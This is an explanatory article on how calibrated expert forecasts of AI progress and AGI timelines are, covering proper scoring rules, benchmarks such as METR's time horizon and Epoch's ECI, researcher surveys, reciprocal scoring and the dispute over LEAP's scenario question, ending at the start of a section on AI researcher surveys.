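# Calibration of Expert Forecasts of AI Progress and Timelines

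## What it means for a forecast of AI progress to be calibrated

Forecasts of AI progress are predictions of what AI systems will be able to do, and by when. AI researchers make them in surveys, practised forecasters make them in tournaments, and research groups derive them from statistical models. Nearly all include a probability. A forecaster may give a 60% chance to some mathematical breakthrough by 2040, or be 80% sure that it will happen within a given range of years. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match how often the events occur. About 80% of the events that a calibrated forecaster calls 80% likely will happen. Checking this takes a record of many forecasts, because an 80% chance is compatible with either outcome of any one event.

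### What forecasters state

The simplest forecast is the probability that an event will happen by a given date. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports forecasts from a standing panel known as LEAP. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics.

When forecasters predict a quantity, such as the best score on a test at the end of the year, they state a prediction interval, which is a range and the probability that the outcome will fall inside it. For example, a forecaster might say with 80% confidence that the score will be between 60% and 85%.

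A timeline forecast spreads probability over the dates when a capability might arrive. The Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. These figures also provide the other two kinds of forecast, a 50% interval from 2027 to 2045 and a probability for a single event by a set date, such as 25% for AGI by 2027. The remaining 25% covers both AGI arriving after 2045 and AGI never arriving.

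In the largest survey of AI researchers, respondents each give their timeline forecast as three pairs of a year and a probability (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). The analyst fits a continuous curve to each person's answers and then merges the curves, and both steps require judgement. Merging also hides how much of the spread comes from each expert's own uncertainty and how much from disagreement between experts. On the LEAP panel, each accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts. A wide group curve can therefore come from people who are individually quite sure of themselves but disagree, and the group could be well calibrated even if none of its members were.

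### Calibration, coverage and sharpness

Interval forecasts are checked for calibration by comparing nominal coverage, the probability the forecaster stated, with coverage, the share of outcomes that fell inside the intervals. Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022) give the usual interpretation in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, which is that 90% intervals should contain around 90% of the observed values, intervals that contain too few are overconfident, and intervals that contain too many are underconfident.

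Sharpness is how narrow a forecast's intervals are or, for the probability of an event, how far that probability is from the base rate. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) point out that sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so it can be measured before the outcomes are known, whereas calibration depends on both forecasts and outcomes. Their rule for judging forecasters is to maximise sharpness subject to calibration.

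"Probabilistic Forecasts, Calibration and Sharpness" uses a simulated weather problem to show why calibration is not enough. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer draws a "state of the atmosphere" μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An expert who sees μ forecasts the distribution the outcome is drawn from. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always gives the long-run distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 2. Both forecasters' intervals contain the outcome as often as they should, but the expert's 80% interval is about 2.6 units wide and the climatologist's about 3.6, so the expert's forecast is more informative and equally reliable. A third forecaster assigns each round at random to one of three assistants, all of whom use a wrong distribution. Their errors nearly cancel, so the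 long-run share of outcomes below any stated quantile is within about 0.003 of the stated share. This forecaster would pass a check of coverage even though every forecast was faulty.

*Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) reports that statisticians generally agree forecasts should be calibrated, but not that sharpness is needed as a further criterion. Sharpness seems hard to do without when choosing between AI forecasters, though, as a small invented example shows.

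Suppose Ada and Ben each give an 80% interval for the best AI score on each of ten tests at the end of the year. Ada's intervals are typically six percentage points wide, and five of them contain the result. Ben writes "0% to 100%" every time, so all ten of his do. A calibrated forecaster would expect eight of the ten intervals to contain the result. Ada's coverage is 50% against a nominal 80%, so she is overconfident. If the ten questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would capture five or fewer results only about 3% of the time.

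Ben's ten hits are weaker evidence of miscalibration by themselves, since a calibrated forecaster would get all ten about 11% of the time. But his intervals run from 0 to 100, and a percentage score cannot fall outside that range, so the true probability of a hit was 100% and he put it at 80%. He is underconfident, and his forecasts are uninformative. Yet he has more hits than Ada, and his hit rate is also closer to the nominal 80%, missing it by 20 percentage points while hers misses by 30.

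Cleo copies Ben's interval on eight questions and answers the other two with "0% to 0.1%", which she knows is wrong. Her coverage is exactly 80%, but her forecasts are as useless as Ben's. To tell these forecasters apart, we have to look at how wide their intervals were and how far the misses fell outside them. Proper scoring rules combine both into one number, designed so that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe.

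Ten questions about AI may also provide much less evidence than ten independent questions would. One new model can raise all ten scores in the same week, and then Ada's five misses are closer to one mistake than to five. Bosse and colleagues advise against formal tests of calibration in most applied work because forecasts are often correlated.

### What the forecasts measure

Most short-run questions concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score, usually the percentage that a model gets right. Their drawback is that scores cannot rise above a ceiling. MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts around 90%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and many of the leading models since then have scored in the high 80s, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues,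 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and human researchers checked. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks usually take one to three years to saturate. A forecast of 95% can be too low by at most five points, even if the forecaster badly underestimated the underlying progress.

Two newer measures are designed to avoid the ceiling. One is the time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, where length means the time a skilled human needs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR times human experts on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the model's chance of success against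 task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

METR's time horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, and the model itself usually finishes faster. The model's chance of success varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR says that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

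The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model; Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 of them. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* comes from educational testing, where it allows comparison between students who sat different exams:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, or ECI, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how quickly scores rise with capability around that difficulty. When C equals D, the model should score 50%. Epoch compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on the one with a slope of 0.08 and 72% on the one with a slope of 0.21. Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together.

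The ECI scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it has no maximum. Epoch AI notes that each new fit can shift old values slightly, even for models with no new results, so a question that resolves on the ECI needs to specify which edition counts.

The longest-running surveys of AI researchers collect forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) defines HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast from its 2023 survey was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In the next round, held in December 2024, the 50% year was 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. No instrument measures HLMI, so somebody will have to judge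 whether it has arrived.

### Who forecasts

The researchers in those surveys are domain experts, forecasting within their own field. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the series, which the project has run since 2016 among authors at the leading AI conferences and journals. Superforecasters are generalists selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Members of the public also take part, some as a comparison group and some in open surveys. Modelling groups such as Epoch AI, METR and the AI Futures Project measure trends or explicitly model what drives them.

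Superforecasters have practice in stating probabilities, which most AI researchers lack, but they don't have the researchers' knowledge of AI. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for weighting one kind of expertise above the other in forecasts about AGI. There is some evidence from questions that have since resolved.

### Stable trends and structural breaks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, put the 50% horizon of leading models such as o3 at around 110 minutes, with a doubling about every seven months since 2019. Two more years at that rate would give a horizon of about 20 hours. Forecasters shouldn't expect exactly 20, because individual models land above or below the trend line and its slope is itself an estimate. If past models had mostly stayed within a factor of two of the trend, a forecaster could reasonably give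 a range of 10 to 40 hours. This is ordinary uncertainty around a stable trend, and past errors are a fair guide to its size.

A structural break is a change in the process behind the series, after which earlier errors are no longer a guide to later ones. The same paper suggested that the trend might have sped up since 2024, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the faster pace at a doubling every four months. At that pace, 110 minutes becomes about 117 hours in two years, nearly three times the top of the interval, so a forecaster who had measured every past error correctly could still have missed.

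Data from before a break in a trend are of little use for predicting when the break will come. METR declines to fit a curve that levels off to its own series because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data produce wildly different ceilings. The Astral Codex Ten post makes a similar argument about its AGI dates. It puts the point where the time-horizon trend crosses human level around the early end of its range. AI that speeds up AI research could bring the date forward, and a wall or a shortage of computing power could push it back. The post describes the possible speedup as one of its biggest unknowns. Probabilities like these rest on judgement because they can't be calculated from a record of past errors.

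An apparent change in the rate of AI progress can also come from how progress is measured. Sarma and colleagues list changes in evaluation metrics, along with changes in model design and training, among the things that could end an established trend. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and the time horizon may be a shared measurement artefact. This makes no difference to a forecaster whose question resolves on the ECI, because their interval has to contain the reported value whatever caused it, but it matters a good deal to someone who reads the same curve as evidence about HLMI.

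### From questions that resolve to one that has not

A fair number of short-term questions about AI now resolve. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, reviewed a survey of forecasts for 2025 after the year ended. The forecasts that people most want to rely on are about AGI or HLMI, and none of those have resolved.

Surveying more forecasters does not provide more outcomes for testing calibration. The 2023 figure for HLMI pooled 1,714 responses, but they all concern the same event. Even the arrival of HLMI will settle little about calibration. If it comes in 2035, that date will fall at some percentile of each person's distribution, and a single outcome at any percentile is consistent with good calibration. The years before it arrives are only slightly more informative. The researchers gave a 10% chance of HLMI by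 the end of 2027, so if it has not arrived by then, the result will be the one they considered nine times as likely. That result would be strong evidence only against a forecaster who had given a high probability, such as 90%.

Researchers now disagree even about whether AGI has arrived. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that in an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, 22.3% said it already exists.

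The evidence therefore has to come from questions that do resolve, and Sarma and colleagues warn that calibration on those questions may not carry over to long-range ones. They compare asking whether a system will pass 90% on MMLU by a given year with asking when AI will reach human-level general intelligence. Unlike the second question, the first has a clear criterion and gives forecasters an answer to learn from within a year or two. Each added decade also leaves more time for a structural break. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older AI timeline predictions, in which the experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed, though most of the 95 were informal and had vague targets.

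Good calibration on short-run questions could still carry over to long-run ones, because making intervals wide enough is partly a habit. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 allowed one of the few direct tests of whether short-run accuracy goes with particular long-run views. Until there are more such tests, a poor short-run record seems more informative than a good one, because short-run forecasting is easier. If half of the outcomes fall outside a forecaster's 80% intervals for next year's benchmark scores, there is little reason to take the same person's 80% interval for AGI at face value.

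## How forecasts are scored, including those that have not resolved

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they believe. If the rule is strictly proper, they can expect a worse score from any other answer. The scores below are penalties, so lower is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to a 1950 paper by Brier, who wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game.

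### Scores for the probability of an event

Write p for the stated probability of an event, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The two common scores are:

Brier score = (p − y)²

log score = −ln p if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it does not

The Brier and log scores are both proper, meaning that a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by stating the probability she believes. If she believes the probability is q and states p, her expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term does not depend on p, and the second is zero only when p equals q, so the expected score is lowest there. For the log score, the slope of the expected penalty with respect to p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)). This is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the expected penalty is again lowest when p equals q.

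Many reasonable-looking scores reward forecasters for reporting something other than what they believe. The absolute error is the distance between the forecast p and the outcome y. For someone who believes the probability is q, its expected value is q + p(1 − 2q). This is a straight line in p, so the best report is always at one end of the scale, and someone who believes that AI has a 30% chance of passing a test should say 0%. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds explain this in a footnote to *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, but they propose a score with the same flaw. Their Brier Index is (1 − √Brier score) × 100%, so always saying 50% earns 50% and perfect foresight earns 100%. They call it strictly proper because it ranks forecasters exactly as the Brier score does but, as a reader objected under their post, keeping the ranking is not enough to make a score proper. On a single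 question the index is 100% minus the absolute error, so the forecaster who believes 30% should again say 0%. The index is still a readable way to report results.

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 2% chance and another gives it 9%.

| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, it doesn't | Log, event happens | Log, it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.960 | 0.0004 | 3.91 | 0.02 |
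| 9% | 0.828 | 0.0081 | 2.41 | 0.09 |

If one forecaster gives an event a 2% chance, another gives it 9%, and it happens, both did badly. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25 on the Brier score and 0.69 on the log score, and lower is better on both. The 9% forecaster gave the event four and a half times as much probability, yet her Brier score is only 14% lower (0.83 against 0.96), because both scores are close to the maximum of 1. The log score has no maximum. A forecast of 0.01% would get a Brier score of 0.9998, hardly worse than the 2% forecaster's, but a log score of 9.21. A forecast of 0% would get an infinite log score, and the forecaster's average would stay infinite however accurate her later forecasts were.

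Organisers sometimes cap the log score to avoid infinite penalties. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe a US influenza forecasting challenge that cut off the score at 10, and note that the capped score is no longer proper. Waghmare and Ziegel report that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score. The choice of score matters because, as they point out, two proper scores can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently, however many questions the forecasters answer.

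### Scores for intervals and whole distributions

For quantities, forecasters often state quantiles. A 90% quantile is a value that the outcome has a 90% chance of falling below. If a forecaster states r as the quantile at level τ, and the outcome is y, the score is the quantile loss, also known as the pinball loss:

quantile loss = τ(y − r) if y is above r, (1 − τ)(r − y) if y is below r

When a forecaster reports r as their 90% quantile, the penalty is 0.9 for each unit by which the outcome exceeds r and 0.1 for each unit by which it falls short. Raising r slightly therefore increases the penalty by 0.1 per unit if the outcome is below r and reduces it by 0.9 per unit if the outcome is above. The expected increase and reduction are equal when the forecaster believes the outcome is nine times as likely to be below r as above it, which is when r is their true 90% quantile. *Strictly Proper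 Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) proves the result for any level and for several quantiles at once.

An 80% interval normally runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile, so its score can combine the quantile losses of its two ends. Let l and u be those ends, and let α be the probability left outside the interval, here 0.2. Adding the two losses and multiplying by 2/α gives:

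interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the interval to the outcome, if it missed)

For an 80% interval, 2/α is 10. Raising the upper end by one point always adds 1 to the score, but it also subtracts 10 if the outcome lies beyond the new upper end. This lowers the expected score as long as the chance of exceeding the upper end is more than 10%, so the expected score is again lowest when the upper end is the forecaster's honest 90% quantile.

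Suppose a forecaster's 80% interval for a benchmark score is 20 to 70, and the result is 94. The interval is 50 points wide and the result is 24 points above it, so the interval score is 50 + 10 × 24 = 290, where lower is better. An interval of 20 to 100 would have scored 80. If the result had been 60, the wider interval would have scored 30 points worse than the narrower one, 80 against 50. With a result of 94, the narrower interval scores 210 points worse, as much as the extra width would add over seven questions where both intervals contain the result.

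The interval score, where lower is better, also distinguishes between Ada, Ben and Cleo, which coverage could not do. Ben's "0% to 100%" scores 100 on every question. If the five misses of Ada's six-point intervals averaged four points, her average score is 26. It would match Ben's only if those misses averaged nearly 19 points. If the results on the two tests where Cleo wrote "0% to 0.1%" were both 70%, each of those answers scores about 699 and her average is about 220.

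Coverage and average width can mislead even when used together. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 steps of a process whose volatility keeps changing and compared three ways of making 95% intervals, all of which had coverage within 0.1 percentage points of 95%. The narrowest method had an average width of 3.79 and a score of 10.64, where lower is better. Another had an average width of 4.00 and a score of 9.55. The narrowest method reduced its average width by shrinking the interval to a point when the process was most volatile. Someone forecasting AI progress could do the same by giving wide ranges in quiet years and narrow ones in the years that are hardest to predict.

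When a forecaster gives a whole distribution, a common score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Here F(x) is the stated probability that the outcome y is at most x, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if y ≤ x and 0 if not. At each x, the squared term is the Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most x". The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over every threshold x, so it is proper for the same reason the Brier score is.

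For example, a forecaster puts half her probability on 60 and half on 100, and the outcome is 94. Her F(x) is 0.5 between 60 and 100, so she is off by 0.5 at every threshold in that range, and her CRPS is 0.5² × 40 = 10. Another forecaster puts all his probability on 70 and scores 24, because the CRPS of a single-point forecast is its distance from the outcome. When forecasters state only a few intervals, a weighted average of their interval scores approximates the CRPS. Bracher and colleagues recommended this average for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which asked each team for a median and 11 intervals.

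The CRPS depends on how far the forecast was from the outcome, while the log score depends only on the probability given to the value that occurred. The two can disagree when the outcome is far from what anyone expected. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190, one with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, the other with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The forecast centred on 60 gets the better log score because its wider spread and heavier tail put slightly more probability on 190. The forecast centred on 80 gets the better weighted interval score because it was closer. They argue that the closer forecast is more useful for decisions such as how many hospital beds to prepare. When AI progress exceeds all the forecasts, the choice of score likewise determines whether the forecaster who expressed more uncertainty or the one who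 guessed higher is rated better.

### How much a few questions can show

A score from ten questions is a noisy measure of skill. The chance that exactly k of a calibrated forecaster's ten independent 80% intervals contain the outcome is C(10, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(10 − k), where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of ten. Summing this from k = 0 to k = 5 gives a 3.3% chance of a record at least as poor as Ada's. The opposite mistake, taking an overconfident forecaster for a calibrated one, is easier to make. A forecaster whose 80% intervals contain only 60% of outcomes in the long run will still get eight or more out of ten 17% of the time, and so look calibrated. It takes 64 independent questions for a ten-point shortfall in coverage to equal two standard errors.

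Telling forecasters apart takes more questions when the events are rare. Suppose that a type of event happens 9% of the time, one forecaster always says 9% and another always says 2%. The better forecaster's advantage in Brier score averages 0.0049 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.04. Her lead would reach two standard errors only after roughly 270 independent questions, or about 180 with the log score. No set of questions about rare AI breakthroughs is likely to be that large.

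These calculations all assume that the questions are independent. Suppose instead that in one year out of five a new training method pushes every benchmark result above every forecaster's 80% interval, and in the other four years every result falls inside. Over the long run, 80% of results fall inside the intervals, so a forecaster is calibrated. But in any single year she has a 20% chance of missing on all ten questions. If the questions were independent, that chance would be about one in ten million.

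The same example shows that a good record can also be weak evidence. After four quiet years, this forecaster would have forty hits out of forty, but we would have learned almost nothing about the fifth year. Real questions fall somewhere between independence and complete dependence. If hits on any two of n questions have a correlation of ρ, the hit rate is about as informative as one from n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent questions. With a correlation of 0.3, ten questions are as informative as about 2.7 independent ones, and a hundred are only as informative as 3.3. Adding more benchmarks for the same year therefore helps very little, while spreading forecasts over several years helps much more.

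Forecasters also need to be compared on the same questions and the same dates. The usual average of Brier scores starts on the day a forecaster first answers, so people can improve their scores by waiting for more information. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, point out that filling in the missing days with the group's average forecast does not fully remove this advantage, since the group also improves with time. They propose strictly proper scores that combine accuracy with timing and test them on 9,694 forecasters and 498 geopolitical questions. The new scores led to different conclusions about who had the most foresight. Forecasting the best AI score at the end of December is much easier in November than in January, so a table that mixes forecasts from both months mostly measures when people answered.

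### Timelines that are still open

A timeline forecast has no outcome until the event happens, but we learn something about the forecast from each year that passes without the event. A forecaster's survival probability for a date is the probability she gave to the event not happening by then, or one minus the probability she gave to it happening. If the date passes without the event, we can apply the log score to her survival probability.

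Suppose one forecaster gave AGI a 30% chance of arriving by a certain date, another gave it 5%, and the date passes without it. They had given this outcome probabilities of 70% and 95%, so their log scores are 0.36 and 0.05. The likelihood ratio in favour of the more sceptical forecaster is 0.95 / 0.70, or only 1.36. The logarithm of this ratio is the difference between the two log scores, as Gneiting and Raftery note. Someone who had found the forecasters equally credible should now favour the sceptic by 58% to 42%. If AGI had arrived, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.30 / 0.05 = 6 in favour of the less sceptical forecaster, and the same person should have favoured that forecaster by 86% to 14%.

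If AGI has not arrived by a given date, the likelihood ratio between two forecasts is the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to that outcome, however many times the forecasts were checked along the way. The Astral Codex Ten timeline, for example, gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. If AGI does not arrive, the ratio in favour of a rival who was certain it would not come before 2046 is 1.33 after 2027, 2 after 2034 and 4 after 2045. Even two decades without AGI would therefore give the rival noticeable but not overwhelming support.

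The CRPS can also score an unresolved timeline forecast if the integral stops at the present. It then adds up the Brier scores for "has it arrived by this date?" over all past dates and leaves out the part of the curve that nobody can check yet. This version also works for forecasters who give some chance to "never", whose distributions lack the finite mean that the ordinary CRPS requires.

When reviewing a list of milestones, it is easy to forget those that have not arrived, and leaving them out seriously biases the result. Suppose forecasters consider a hundred AI milestones and say that each is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years, so their median forecast for each is year 10. If they are exactly right, 25 of the milestones will have arrived after five years, all of them before the median date and on average seven and a half years early. A reviewer who counts only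 these would conclude that the forecasters badly underestimated progress, even though 25% of the milestones arrived within five years, just as they forecast.

Scoring only the forecasts that have resolved introduces bias, because a milestone can arrive earlier than expected long before any can be shown to be later than expected. Questions about whether an event will happen by a deadline have the same problem, since they can resolve "yes" on any day but can't resolve "no" until the deadline. Halfway to the deadline, every resolved question may be a "yes", and a well-calibrated forecaster who gave each of them 40% will look as though she should have said 100%.

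A reviewer can score forecasts before all of them have resolved by choosing a date, taking all the milestones on the original list, and comparing how many had arrived by then with how many the forecasters expected. This requires the probability each forecaster gave for that date. If a forecaster gave a full timeline, an analyst can get that probability by fitting a curve to the answers. The reviewer has to guess it for forecasters who gave only a median year or a probability for one distant deadline.

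### Testing how forecasters change their minds

The revisions forecasters make while a question is open can also be checked without knowing the outcome. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, base their test on the idea that people who keep changing their minds should, on average, become more certain. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecaster's probability, p. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

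The proof takes two steps. If a forecaster moves from p to p′, then some algebra shows that:

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

The left side is movement minus the fall in uncertainty. If a rational forecaster expected her next revision to raise or lower her forecast on average, she would already have made that change. The average value of p′ is therefore p, and the right side averages zero.

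Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses and the probability that both will be heads, which starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero, and the movement is 0.25² = 1/16. If it is heads, the probability goes to 50% and then to either 0% or 100%, and the total movement is 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. Each path has a 50% chance, so the expected movement is 3/16, which equals the starting uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

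Augenblick and Rabin then applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters who had predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than their fall in uncertainty justified. Forecasters who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others, so this looks like a stable habit. In a large sports betting market, movement and the fall in uncertainty were close to equal once the researchers removed very rapid price changes. In simple models, people move too much if they overreact to news or forget what they knew before, and too little if they underreact or cling to their first opinion.

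The test is much weaker for a single forecaster and a single question about AGI. Suppose her probability of AGI by 2035 goes from 5% to 10%, then 20%, then 35%. Her total movement is 0.035, but p(1 − p) has risen from 0.048 to 0.228 when it should on average have fallen. This suggests she was too slow to take the evidence seriously. But one such climb is weak evidence, because a rational belief that starts at 5% can reach 35% up to one time in seven. Augenblick and Rabin show that a single series of very small movements is never enough to reject rationality either.

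Forecasters often publish a changing year of arrival rather than a changing probability, which makes it harder to test whether they update rationally. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however wild, could come from rational updating if the possible outcomes are spread widely enough. Someone whose expected year for AGI jumps from 2045 to 2032 and back may have good reasons. To test her updating, we need either her probability for a fixed date or her whole distribution each time. If she updates rationally, the expected squared movement should equal the expected fall in variance.

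### Scoring forecasters against each other

Rational revisions are not necessarily accurate, so some researchers have looked for a substitute to score forecasts against while the outcome is unknown. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recruit forecasters with strong records, divide them into two groups, and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. If a forecaster expects the other group to work hard and report what they find, her best guess at their median is her own best guess at the truth.

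The argument depends on that expectation. Karger and colleagues give the example of three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if they all agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, and none of them would gain by changing their answer. The same is true if they all say 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. 500 million is the only stable answer if everyone knows that at least one of them will do the modelling regardless, and that anyone else who does it will reach the same figure.

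Other problems can arise even when forecasters work hard. Two friends in opposite groups can agree on their answers in advance. Someone with private information may leave it out of their forecast because they expect the other group not to have it, although this matters less in large groups. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that none of them finds it is only 0.5%. A forecaster who thinks the other group is biased also has a reason to copy the bias. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records are unlikely to be biased. Superforecasters have been well calibrated on elections and economic statistics, which gives that reply some support in those areas, but nobody has a record on AGI.

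Forecasts on unresolved questions can be scored against the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. Researchers tested this method on questions that would resolve. In June 2021, they asked 1,284 online participants to predict ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned participants to three groups, telling the first that their forecasts would be scored against the outcomes, the second that they would be scored against the panel's forecasts, and the third that they would not be scored. Measured by the squared error of their median forecasts, the first two groups were about equally accurate (p = 0.40 for the difference), and both were more accurate than the third.

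Participants with reciprocal scoring did slightly worse on the full distributions than those scored against outcomes (p = 0.03). This result is hard to interpret because the researchers measured accuracy by the squared distance between each stated percentile and the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery show that this kind of score is improper. Forecasters get their best expected score by giving the mean for every percentile, so the measure favours people who state too little uncertainty. The experiment supports reciprocal scoring for central estimates less than a month ahead, but provides little evidence on whether it produces well-calibrated intervals.

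*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) nevertheless recommends the method for long-range scenarios that are hard to score objectively. It could well make people think harder about such questions, since participants in the experiment who expected any kind of score were more accurate than those who expected none. But if both groups share a mistaken view of AI progress, they will predict each other's forecasts very well even though those forecasts are wrong.

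### The dispute over LEAP's scenario question

A similar idea is to let a panel decide later what happened, and to score forecasters on how well they predicted its decision. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) used this approach with LEAP, its standing panel. It described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would then choose each one as the best match. In its 2025 report, FRI presented the answers as probabilities, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

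A forecast of vote share is not a probability, because panellists with very different views about AI can give the same answer. One might answer 25% because she is sure that progress will be moderate but expects a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid anyway. Another might answer 25% because she gives rapid progress a 25% chance and expects everyone to agree on whether it happened.

The blogger titotal distinguishes three questions that the report had treated as one: how likely rapid progress is, how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common choice, and what share of the panel will choose it. FRI asked the third. To show that the answers differ, titotal imagines an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance of choosing it by mistake if progress isn't. Her probability that the panel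 chooses "rapid" is 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%.

For the share of votes, titotal imagines a panel of 57 and an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 49 of the panellists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and about a fifth of them to do so otherwise. Under squared error, which FRI used, her best answer is the average of the two shares weighted by their probabilities, about 35%. Under absolute error, it is the median, about 20%. The same 23% belief could therefore lead to an answer of 20%, 35% or 36%, and few panellists are likely to have done this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey. At least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread the question.

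FRI corrected the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will choose the rapid scenario. It also defended the design, saying that experts may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so a direct question about progress would have no clear resolution, whereas FRI can count votes. Ezra Karger of FRI added that an expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully predict what his colleagues will say. He also argued that the problem had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence, and titotal accepts that the criticism does not undermine the report as a whole.

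The correction fixes the description, but it's still unclear what the panellists meant by their answers. Some probably gave their own probability of rapid progress and others a share of votes, so the published average of 23% mixes the two. FRI can still score that average in 2030 as a forecast of the vote. However, it is not a reliable measure of the experts' probability of rapid progress, and a good score on it would not be evidence that they were calibrated about AI.

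A critic who had raised the problem before titotal's post also objects to the scenarios. Even the slow scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, and panellists had no option for less progress. FRI had asked for the best match, so a panellist who expected almost no progress would still have to predict votes for "slow". The original report left out the words "best matching" when it gave the 23% figure, and FRI agreed to add them.

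As a replacement, the post suggests first asking experts directly how likely they think each scenario is. They would then estimate how likely each scenario is to be the panel's most common choice, and what share of the panel would agree with them if progress really were rapid. In 2030, FRI could score the answers about the panel. Until then, readers would have the experts' own probabilities.

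## Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, using almost identical questions, so the surveys are a good record of how researchers' expectations have changed. They are less reliable evidence of what any researcher believes, because a small change in the question can shift the answers by decades.

### Four rounds and a follow-up

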